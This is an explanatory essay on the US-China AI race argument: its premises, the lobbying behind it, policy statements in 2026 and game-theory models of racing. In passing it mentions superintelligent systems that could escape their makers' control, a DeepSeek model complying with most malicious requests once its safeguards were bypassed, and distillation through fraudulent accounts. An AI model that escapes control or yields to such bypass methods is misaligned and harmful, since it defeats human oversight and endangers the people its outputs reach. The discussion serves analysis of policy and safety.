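# The AI Race Argument and the Difficulty of Judging a Rival State

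## What the race argument claims

The race argument is the claim that a country must develop artificial intelligence (AI) fast because a rival state will otherwise get ahead and use its advantage. Americans make it most often, about China, and usually to oppose a specific measure such as a safety rule, a state law or a pause in development. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Vice President JD Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. Democrats use the argument too. Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that if the United States fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects these statements to dispute them.

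Much of the race argument is about China. American officials can count the data centres in the United States and ask American companies for test results, but they have to infer China's progress, and even more so its intentions, from evidence that Beijing has reasons to hide or distort.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most versions of the race argument concern future frontier models rather than today's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Writers often blur the two. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress, defined AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer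 to superintelligence. Forecasts also vary a lot. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and if that speedup outweighs the growing difficulty of the research, progress accelerates. The extreme case is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, given how much AI coding agents now contribute to AI engineering.

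A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 about advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. American companies design the best of these chips, and the US government restricts China's access to them through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or computing services to a foreign country. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend.

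### Five premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. A rival state is developing powerful AI and will continue whatever we do.
2. Being first, or well ahead, gives a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival would use that advantage to our serious harm.
4. Slowing down would hand the rival the lead.
5. That harm outweighs the danger of developing AI fast.

If any of these claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows, though another argument might still support it. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. For instance, proof that China spends heavily on AI has no bearing on whether a lead would last.

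The claim that China will continue whatever the United States does is partly about what China is doing now and partly about what it would do if the United States slowed down. Budgets, chip purchases, published research and official plans give imperfect evidence of the first, but nobody can observe the second in advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no state is certain to race, and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to start. If so, American acceleration could create the competitor that was supposed to justify it. Others doubt that there is a competitor even now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls a US-China race for dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two parties trying to win.

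To judge whether an advantage would be large and lasting, researchers can look at how long countries kept their leads in earlier technologies and measure how quickly followers match each new frontier model. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that AI might break with the historical pattern.

The evidence on whether a rival would do serious harm is its conduct and its own words. The argument needs less of this evidence the bigger the advantage the rival would gain. A state with a modest technological edge is dangerous mainly if it has hostile aims, but one that could overpower everyone else is a grave threat to national security even if its present leaders mean well, because other states would have no defence if those leaders changed their minds. Proponents who expect a decisive strategic advantage therefore need to know rather little about Chinese intentions.

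The claim that slowing down gives up the lead depends on how large the lead is and how the follower makes progress. A follower that does its own research will pass a rival that stops, while one that mostly copies can catch up but then has less left to copy.

The last premise compares two dangers, and the evidence for it comes from safety research, incidents, experiments with AI systems and models of competition. The comparison also depends on values, because people disagree about how bad foreign domination would be compared with a loss of control over AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated the premise bluntly, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

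These premises are not independent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that three dangers follow from this. A system able to defeat a nuclear-armed superpower could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Rivals would have a rational motive to attack before it was finished. And whoever controlled it would hold enormous power at home, which weakens the claim that racing would protect democracy. The danger of racing therefore grows with the power at stake. A proponent who plays down the danger by saying that AI is a fairly ordinary technology also weakens the reason to race.

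The race argument also assumes that AGI is feasible soon. This assumption usually goes unlisted, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it first in their reconstruction. If AGI is decades off, there is little reason to give up caution for speed now.

### Military power and economic position

Proponents disagree about what the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that it would be military dominance, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, and Lawfare reported that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the thesis.

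Aschenbrenner's model was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had, by his estimate, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He argued that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of one to three years would be as great an advantage as the coalition's. He thought it would overcome even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might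 be sufficient.

The step from Iraq to a nuclear power is the weakest part of the argument, because Iraq could not retaliate against American cities. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. Nobody can yet test whether they would work.

Aschenbrenner forecast what China would do "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", but he said outright that he did not know the party's intentions. He did claim to know China's capacity, arguing that it could make adequate chips, build power plants faster than the United States, and steal American algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded labs. He concluded that Americans should assume an all-out Chinese effort. That assumption is a reasonable basis for deciding how well to guard a lab, since extra security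 does little harm if the assumption proves wrong. It is a much weaker basis for haste, because rushing in response to a mistaken assumption could itself do the damage.

The USCC went further in November 2024. All 12 commissioners approved a report whose leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which gives orders top priority under American defence procurement rules. They argued on military and economic grounds that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will shift the balance of power and benefit economically far into the century. Yet the key findings on AI in the report's summary put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models, describe China as advancing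 rapidly with mixed success, and mention no Chinese programme to build AGI.

Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, explain how an economic lead could become a military one. If China developed economically transformative AI first, they argue, the gap in output between the two countries could widen exponentially. They point to the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan began with better-performing forces but lost to a larger industrial base. American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft, and the United States eventually supplied two-thirds of what the Allies needed. This version of the argument doesn't require a superweapon, but it does require the gains from AI to stay with the country that develops transformative AI first. Arbel and Tokson doubt that they would, because users switch easily between AI products, few network effects lock them in, and the leading companies change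 places every month or so. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but so is a lead in any other major industry, and governments still weigh regulation of those industries case by case.

### A lead that buys time for safety

Some proponents want a lead because they take the dangers of AI seriously. Aschenbrenner expected severe problems in controlling superhuman systems and thought that developers might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute to alignment research. He thought they could use part of a two-year lead for this but would not dare to if they were only two months ahead. He dismissed a treaty as fanciful, because governments that took the danger seriously would also see how much a country could gain by cheating.

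People who worry about AI find this version hardest to dismiss, since its purpose is to make slowing down possible later. But it requires the leading government to know roughly how long its lead is, and then to give up some of it by slowing down. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would slow down, given its stated aim of global dominance in AI and its limited concern with alignment. The fear of China that justified building the lead would also remain when it was time to give some of it up.

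### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, combined several of these arguments in *2028*. The Decoder noted in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* that the company released it during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

Anthropic expects transformative AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028. It argues that whichever political systems build it first will shape the rules and norms for its use. This matters because authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people for surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. The company cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

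The race argument also has a military part. Anthropic believes that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Its example is its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built an equivalent first, the argument goes, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

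The argument also concerns safety. If Chinese labs are close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

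Anthropic sees compute as the main means for the United States to secure a lead over China. One analysis it cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier because they have talented staff and two workarounds. The first is to get American chips by smuggling them or by renting foreign data centres, which export controls did not cover when the company wrote. The second is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which the labs do through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argues that closing both routes could let the United States lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

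The first scenario describes 2028 after Washington has closed the gaps in its controls. American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing. China will not match that year's releases until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules, most of the world runs on American AI, and Beijing has reasons to negotiate over AI governance and trade. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, but the state pushes them into the economy and the military faster. Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there. China can therefore gain the advantage with slightly worse models. For this reason, Anthropic ranks the intelligence of the models as the most important front of the competition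 but also counts domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His best objection is that organisations take time to adapt to new technology. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers that had AI write all its code had to reorganise its work, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. Ding also disputes that China adopts technology faster, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. These points weaken the second scenario, in which China wins on adoption. They count for less against the Mythos example, because an existing hacking unit can use a new tool without reorganising an army,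 and Ding concedes that the example has some validity. He is less convincing when he mocks the company for moving its date from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, because a delay of a year or so is poor evidence that what it predicts is far away.

If Chinese labs keep up largely by learning from American models (distillation) and running on American chips, as Anthropic argues, then an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. Anthropic's evidence supports tighter controls on chips and model access better than it supports developing AI faster at home. Two of its three recommendations are about holding China back, and the third is about exporting American AI.

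### Whether there is a finish line

Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a point at which one side has won for good. The blogger Scott Alexander bases an objection on this idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He says nobody now asks who won the electricity race, because although Edison, Benz, Ford and Gates got rich, the balance of power stayed roughly the same and every developed country has electricity, cars and computers. He argues that nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not, while most AI progress is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind has slightly worse AI.

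Alexander allows one exception. If AI reached a threshold at which it improved itself extremely fast, a rival six months ahead could have fusion power and starships by the next morning. But he argues that nobody would then have time to correct the system between versions, so alignment should be the biggest worry. He accuses many advocates of treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but as a decisive one when someone raises China.

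The dispute is over how far the exception reaches. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. The jump in military capability has to come so quickly that other states cannot build their own systems in time, and it has to defeat nuclear deterrence. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the jump would be so fast. They argue that returns in technology usually diminish, that chips and electricity would limit even a self-improving system, and that a rival would begin to catch up once its own systems started improving themselves. They add that knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

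That record does not settle the matter, because a follower can stay four months behind while the gap between the two countries' systems grows. If the leader speeds up, each of those months contains more progress. The sceptics' case depends on the acceleration being mild or the lag shrinking as it happens. For the race argument to hold, the acceleration must be strong and people must keep control of the systems throughout, since a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

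A weaker form of the race argument can hold even without a finish line. Prasad and Welch call the competition an indefinite race, like the Anglo-German naval rivalry before 1914, in which no lead was final but falling behind was dangerous at any moment. They fear that if the Chinese government believed it was briefly level with the United States, it might move on Taiwan while it could. Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that the stakes depend on the political setting. Getting the atomic bomb first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

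A country that built AGI first would still have to decide what to do next. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates what the United States would do if it had AGI a year before China and an alarmed China started a crash programme. Would it sabotage the programme, bomb it, buy China off, or enjoy a year of growth and watch? Arbel and Tokson think that only conquest, destruction of the rival's AI research or a credible threat of annihilation would make the win permanent. Aschenbrenner proposed a gentler approach in which America, once it was clearly going to win, would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would wait for the offer, even though it would have most reason to attack in the months before an American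 victory.

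## Whether foreign rivalry sets the pace of AI development

People who make the race argument often add that American companies build AI so fast because China is close behind. The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others are competing with one another for customers, investors and staff, and would move about as fast if China had no AI industry. If the companies are mainly racing each other, Washington could slow all of them with one rule, and none would lose ground to a domestic competitor. Such a rule might still be unsafe, since China could overtake a slower American industry whatever had made it fast.

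### Where the money comes from

Private companies pay for most AI development in the United States. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan cited an estimate that Big Tech would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, and a September 2025 report that Alibaba would go beyond its existing plan to spend $50 billion. Alibaba is one company and its plan covers several years, so these figures don't give a ratio between the two countries, but the gap is clearly large. The funding gap between individual developers is also large. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zhipu AI, a Chinese company whose chief executive wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

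American government spending on AI is small compared with private investment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is less than 0.3% of Big Tech's expected investment for 2026. The Chinese state plays a bigger part, at least in chips. Werner (2024) reports in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry in May 2024.

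Investors who put up hundreds of billions of dollars want a return, and that probably depends more on beating other American companies than on beating Chinese ones. Engineers may also be more concerned with their American rivals. Sihao Huang, interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, guessed that the average engineer at Google DeepMind does not wake up thinking about Baidu's or Alibaba's test scores, and that the biggest competition is "the folks down the streets at Anthropic and OpenAI". But he also said that engineers in Shenzhen were anxious to catch up with the United States and that "winning" mattered a great deal to the Chinese government. If he is right, foreign rivalry drives AI development more in China, which is behind, than in the United States.

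The size of American spending does not rule out a strategic motive. JPMorganChase describes it as a bet that frontier capability brings "unassailable strategic advantage", while China bets on adoption and on putting AI into physical systems. Someone making the American bet would want the widest possible lead, even if they were already comfortably ahead. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a journal article published by the research firm Rhodium Group, also attributes multibillion-dollar investments partly to the fear that the winner will shape the rest of the century.

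The chip trade is a better test, because there the race claim conflicts with commercial interest. A company that believed it was racing China would want to keep the best chips from China. Nvidia, which sells them, called export controls "misguided", and the trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted tighter ones. The Trump administration has also loosened the controls repeatedly, as Rendall and colleagues note. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended this on strategic grounds, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. He may be right, but someone could defend almost any chip policy as the way to beat China.

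Rivalry has had clearer effects on government policy. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials "came back to China". The chip restrictions aimed to slow China down and did little to speed up American companies. The Trump administration has used the race claim to justify removing regulation, speeding up data-centre construction and buying more AI for the military, all of which could speed up AI development at home. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, doubted that rivalry motivates most American policy and thought that people overemphasise it because it is simple.

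On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day. Sacks then said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. But Trump can't have been reacting to the alarm over R1, which came afterwards.

Commercial competition seems to account for most of the spending, and foreign rivalry seems mainly to affect what the government allows. How much that speeds up development depends on how much the rules would have slowed it, and most of the disputed rules never took effect.

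### How companies took up the claim

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced the technology industry's use of the race claim in *When the chips are down*, a study of 28 April 2026. One of them wrote the Transformer investigation, which draws heavily on the study, and another edits Transformer, an online publication about AI. The study and the investigation should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The investigation compares newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony and companies' submissions to the government with contracts, donations and officials' former jobs, and adds interviews with China specialists. This method works well for finding out who said what and what they stood to gain, but it can't show what Congress or the White House would have done if nobody had mentioned China.

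Americans became seriously alarmed about Chinese AI in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, opponents of a federal privacy law, the 2022 antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill used the same argument.

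Military suppliers used the race argument to ask for more spending. One was the data company Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. If he meant all spending, the investment figures above suggest that the United States was spending more. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linking to a five-point plan.

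OpenAI's March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal. Some of the links are plausible, such as the one between Chinese competition and building data centres. Others look more like a wish list, such as citing China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Google's submission referred to a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

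Legislators often heard the claim from industry first. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI oversight hearings, found that industry witnesses tied unfettered development to American values and that several senators then made the same connection. The order suggests that the witnesses influenced the senators, although the senators may also have welcomed an argument they already believed.

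State regulation became the main target. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements told viewers not to let China "get the upper hand", as Arbel and Tokson report. The moratorium did not become law. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to back industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

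Different groups have used the race claim to support opposite policies. Under Biden, a group of researchers, officials and funders who believed AGI was near used it to justify chip controls. Under Trump, investors and executives with close ties to the White House have used it to justify exports and light regulation. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks in the first group.

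### The September 2026 statements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in frontier AI. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), he wanted companies to bring in outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to work with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

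House Speaker Mike Johnson answered the next day, telling CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also opposed Congress "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). On 15 September he said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as saying of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should."

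These two positions are hard to reconcile. A voluntary one-year slowdown by every leading American company would give China as much extra time as a compulsory one. Johnson therefore seems to object more to government compulsion than to lost time. He could reply that under a voluntary slowdown companies would slow down less, or could speed up again sooner if China came close. He also expected Trump and Xi Jinping to discuss AI and perhaps "make commitments to one another", though he rejected an international regulator.

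Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took a softer position that month, saying that AI labs should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, relays his remarks from a Reuters report. The US can hold labs accountable and keep its lead if liability or testing causes little delay.

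In September 2026, the heads of three leading companies were asking to slow down, while the Speaker cited China as the reason government shouldn't make them. This doesn't fit the simple story in which companies claim there is a race and officials repeat it. Industry was divided, however. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had stressed actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. Amodei himself combined his proposal with a call for tighter chip controls on China, and told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down.

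### Abiri's case against giving up regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that dropping safety rules would not make the United States safer, even if the officials are sincere and China really is a dangerous competitor. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that dropping the rules fails to solve them.

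According to Abiri, the race argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that regulation slows companies a lot. He says clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that speed without safeguards improves security on balance. He thinks it would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and leave governments unable to control AGI in the long term. He argues that if each country deregulates for fear of the other, both become more exposed to these dangers.

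The environmental evidence is the weakest part of Abiri's argument. A car maker can absorb a delay of several months, but if an AI company's lead is only a few months, a slow approval process could use up all of it. His first point weakens this objection, since the company loses less if its lead was going to vanish anyway. But rapid copying is also a problem for his proposal. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and let anyone download the result, American safety rules for models will not keep the capability from terrorists for long. Some of the measures he wants to preserve would still help, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to build a pathogen whichever country's model supplied the instructions.

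His argument supports keeping ordinary safety rules much more strongly than it supports a long pause. Rules on testing, disclosure and liability might slow AI development only slightly. A pause is meant to slow development, so its defenders need a different argument.

### When an interested speaker is right

Wang's contracts give him a financial interest in fear of China, so readers have reason to check his figures, but the figures may still be right. Even Werner, who criticises the companies' rhetoric, believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. She says corporate alarm would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed to AI and moving as fast as it could while Washington lagged. She did not think this was the case in August 2024, when China was about a year behind on public tests.

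Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and a narrow interest in competition, and that exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is useful, but the companies' privileged information is limited. They know better than almost anyone how capable their unreleased models are, and their account records can reveal copying by Chinese labs. None of this gives them special knowledge of what the Chinese government intends to do with AI, so their forecasts of Chinese conduct deserve less deference than their reports about the technology.

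Governments also have security reasons of their own. The October 2022 chip controls cost Nvidia sales and came a month before ChatGPT, before most of the lobbying over chatbots, so they are hard to explain as the government simply doing what industry wants. Industry was still involved, however, since a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. Beijing has also acted against commercial interests. In spring 2026 its planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company of Chinese origin (Zhang 2026). Officials in both capitals would probably treat AI as strategically important even without American companies' advertising about it.

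### How a race claim can make itself true

If two governments each believe the other is racing, each has a reason to speed up and can then cite the other's speed as proof. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. It works through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and prompt it to respond.

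Werner describes how this could work between the United States and China. American companies tell Washington that whoever falls behind in AI will live under the other side's rule, and Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders believe the claim, they have reason to speed up, steal model weights or, at worst, move against Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. After the American controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips, and increased its support for domestic chip makers.

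Timing can help show whether the claim of a race created the race or whether it was already under way. China's national AI plan dates from 2017, and its $47.5 billion chip fund of 2024, which looks like a response to US export controls, was the third round of state investment in chips within a decade. China's ambition is therefore older than the controls, though they may have made it more urgent.

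What China is spending more on also matters. A state reacting mainly to export controls would focus on replacing the restricted goods, whereas one already racing to AGI would put its scarce computing power into a few giant training projects. So far the first description fits better. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded with more efficient models, better software and chips that complied with the rules. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, judges that the controls were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. It could still do so, and foreigners might not notice at once.

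The most informative test would be to see what China does when the United States relaxes. If Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency weakened after Washington loosened chip sales, that would suggest Beijing had been reacting to Washington. If the drive continued unchanged, China more likely had its own reasons for it, although Chinese officials might simply expect Washington to tighten the rules again. Records of Chinese policy debates would also help, if researchers could get them. The available evidence about those debates is anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 where a Chinese participant complained that the AI Action Plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

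A race that began with a false belief can still be dangerous once both sides are racing. How it began matters mostly for deciding how to stop it, because reassurance is more likely to work on a rival that sped up out of fear than on one that wanted dominance from the start.

### Inferring motives from speech and money

Chinese commentators apply the same suspicion to Americans who want to slow down. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the *Global Times* that American companies were nervous about how fast Chinese models were improving and wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought an overwhelming lead. American critics similarly attribute calls to speed up to commercial motives. If a commercial interest can explain calls for both speed and restraint,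 finding such an interest doesn't show whether the speaker believes what they say.

Investments are also hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Both a cynic promoting those assets and a sincere person who invested on the basis of the forecast would have argued for racing. Altman's 2017 request for government money can also be read either way, although one official who heard the pitch was unconvinced.

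Public advocacy is somewhat better evidence of sincere belief when it really costs the speaker money and does not cost competitors more. Internal emails and board papers would be better still, because companies write their public submissions to persuade. But many people come to believe what is in their financial interest, so even their private documents might not distinguish conviction from self-interest.

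## What formal models of a race show

A formal model of a race specifies the choices open to each side and each side's payoff for every outcome. The modeler then works out what each side would do if it expected the other to pursue its own interest. The result is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. This analysis doesn't depend on whether the people who make race claims are sincere. It can show which assumptions a conclusion needs, but it can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

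### Two games and the belief that separates them

Suppose that the United States and China each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. Score the outcomes for each country from 0 to 100. Winning safely is worth 100, joint restraint 70, a safe victory by the rival 20, and a catastrophe that ruins both countries 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60. The numbers are only illustrative. If neither government expects a catastrophe, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

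| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **US races** | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The United States and China each get more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 60, although both would get 70 if they both held back. A promise to hold back changes nothing unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

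Now suppose that any race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, whether one country races or both. Every payoff from a race falls by 40%:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 70, 70 | 12, 60 |
| **US races** | 60, 12 | 36, 36 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If China restrains itself, the United States now does better by restraining itself too, because it gets 70 instead of 60. The United States should still race if China does, because it then gets 36 instead of 12. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, and which one occurs depends on whether each country trusts the other to restrain itself.

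With these payoffs, the game changes when the chance of catastrophe passes 30%, because racing alone is then worth less than 70. The estimated risk also determines how much the United States must trust China before holding back. At a 40% risk, it should hold back only if it is more than 71% sure that China will too. At a 60% risk, it needs to be only 35% sure.

Both governments have to believe in the danger, though. If Washington puts the risk at 40% and Beijing puts it at 10%, Beijing expects a payoff of 90 from racing alone and will race. Washington should then race too, even by its own estimate of the risk. To predict China's choice, American officials would need to know how dangerous Chinese leaders think the technology is, as well as what they want from it.

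Different beliefs about the risks and payoffs produce different games. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that at a very low risk both sides may prefer racing together to pausing together, which game theorists call Deadlock. In the example, this happens if joint restraint is worth only 55 and the risk is below about 8%. At the other extreme, a second racer might make a catastrophe much more likely. If one racer creates a 40% risk and two create more than 80%, a country should hold back even when its rival races. Katja Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, listed this effect among the factors that determine whether rushing is a losing move. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation.

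### When a shared danger drops out of the choice

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, which it calls the cancellation effect. A catastrophe that ruins everyone harms a country equally whoever causes it, so the risk doesn't affect the choice between racing and letting the rival win. In the right-hand column of the tables, where China races, the United States gets three times as much by racing as by holding back (60 against 20, or 36 against 12), and this ratio stays the same however likely the catastrophe is.

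The paper uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which rational players race even though they expect a net loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more races then carry an expected net loss but no single player gains a reason to stop.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, companies race above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more companies also raises total speed and the risk of doom.

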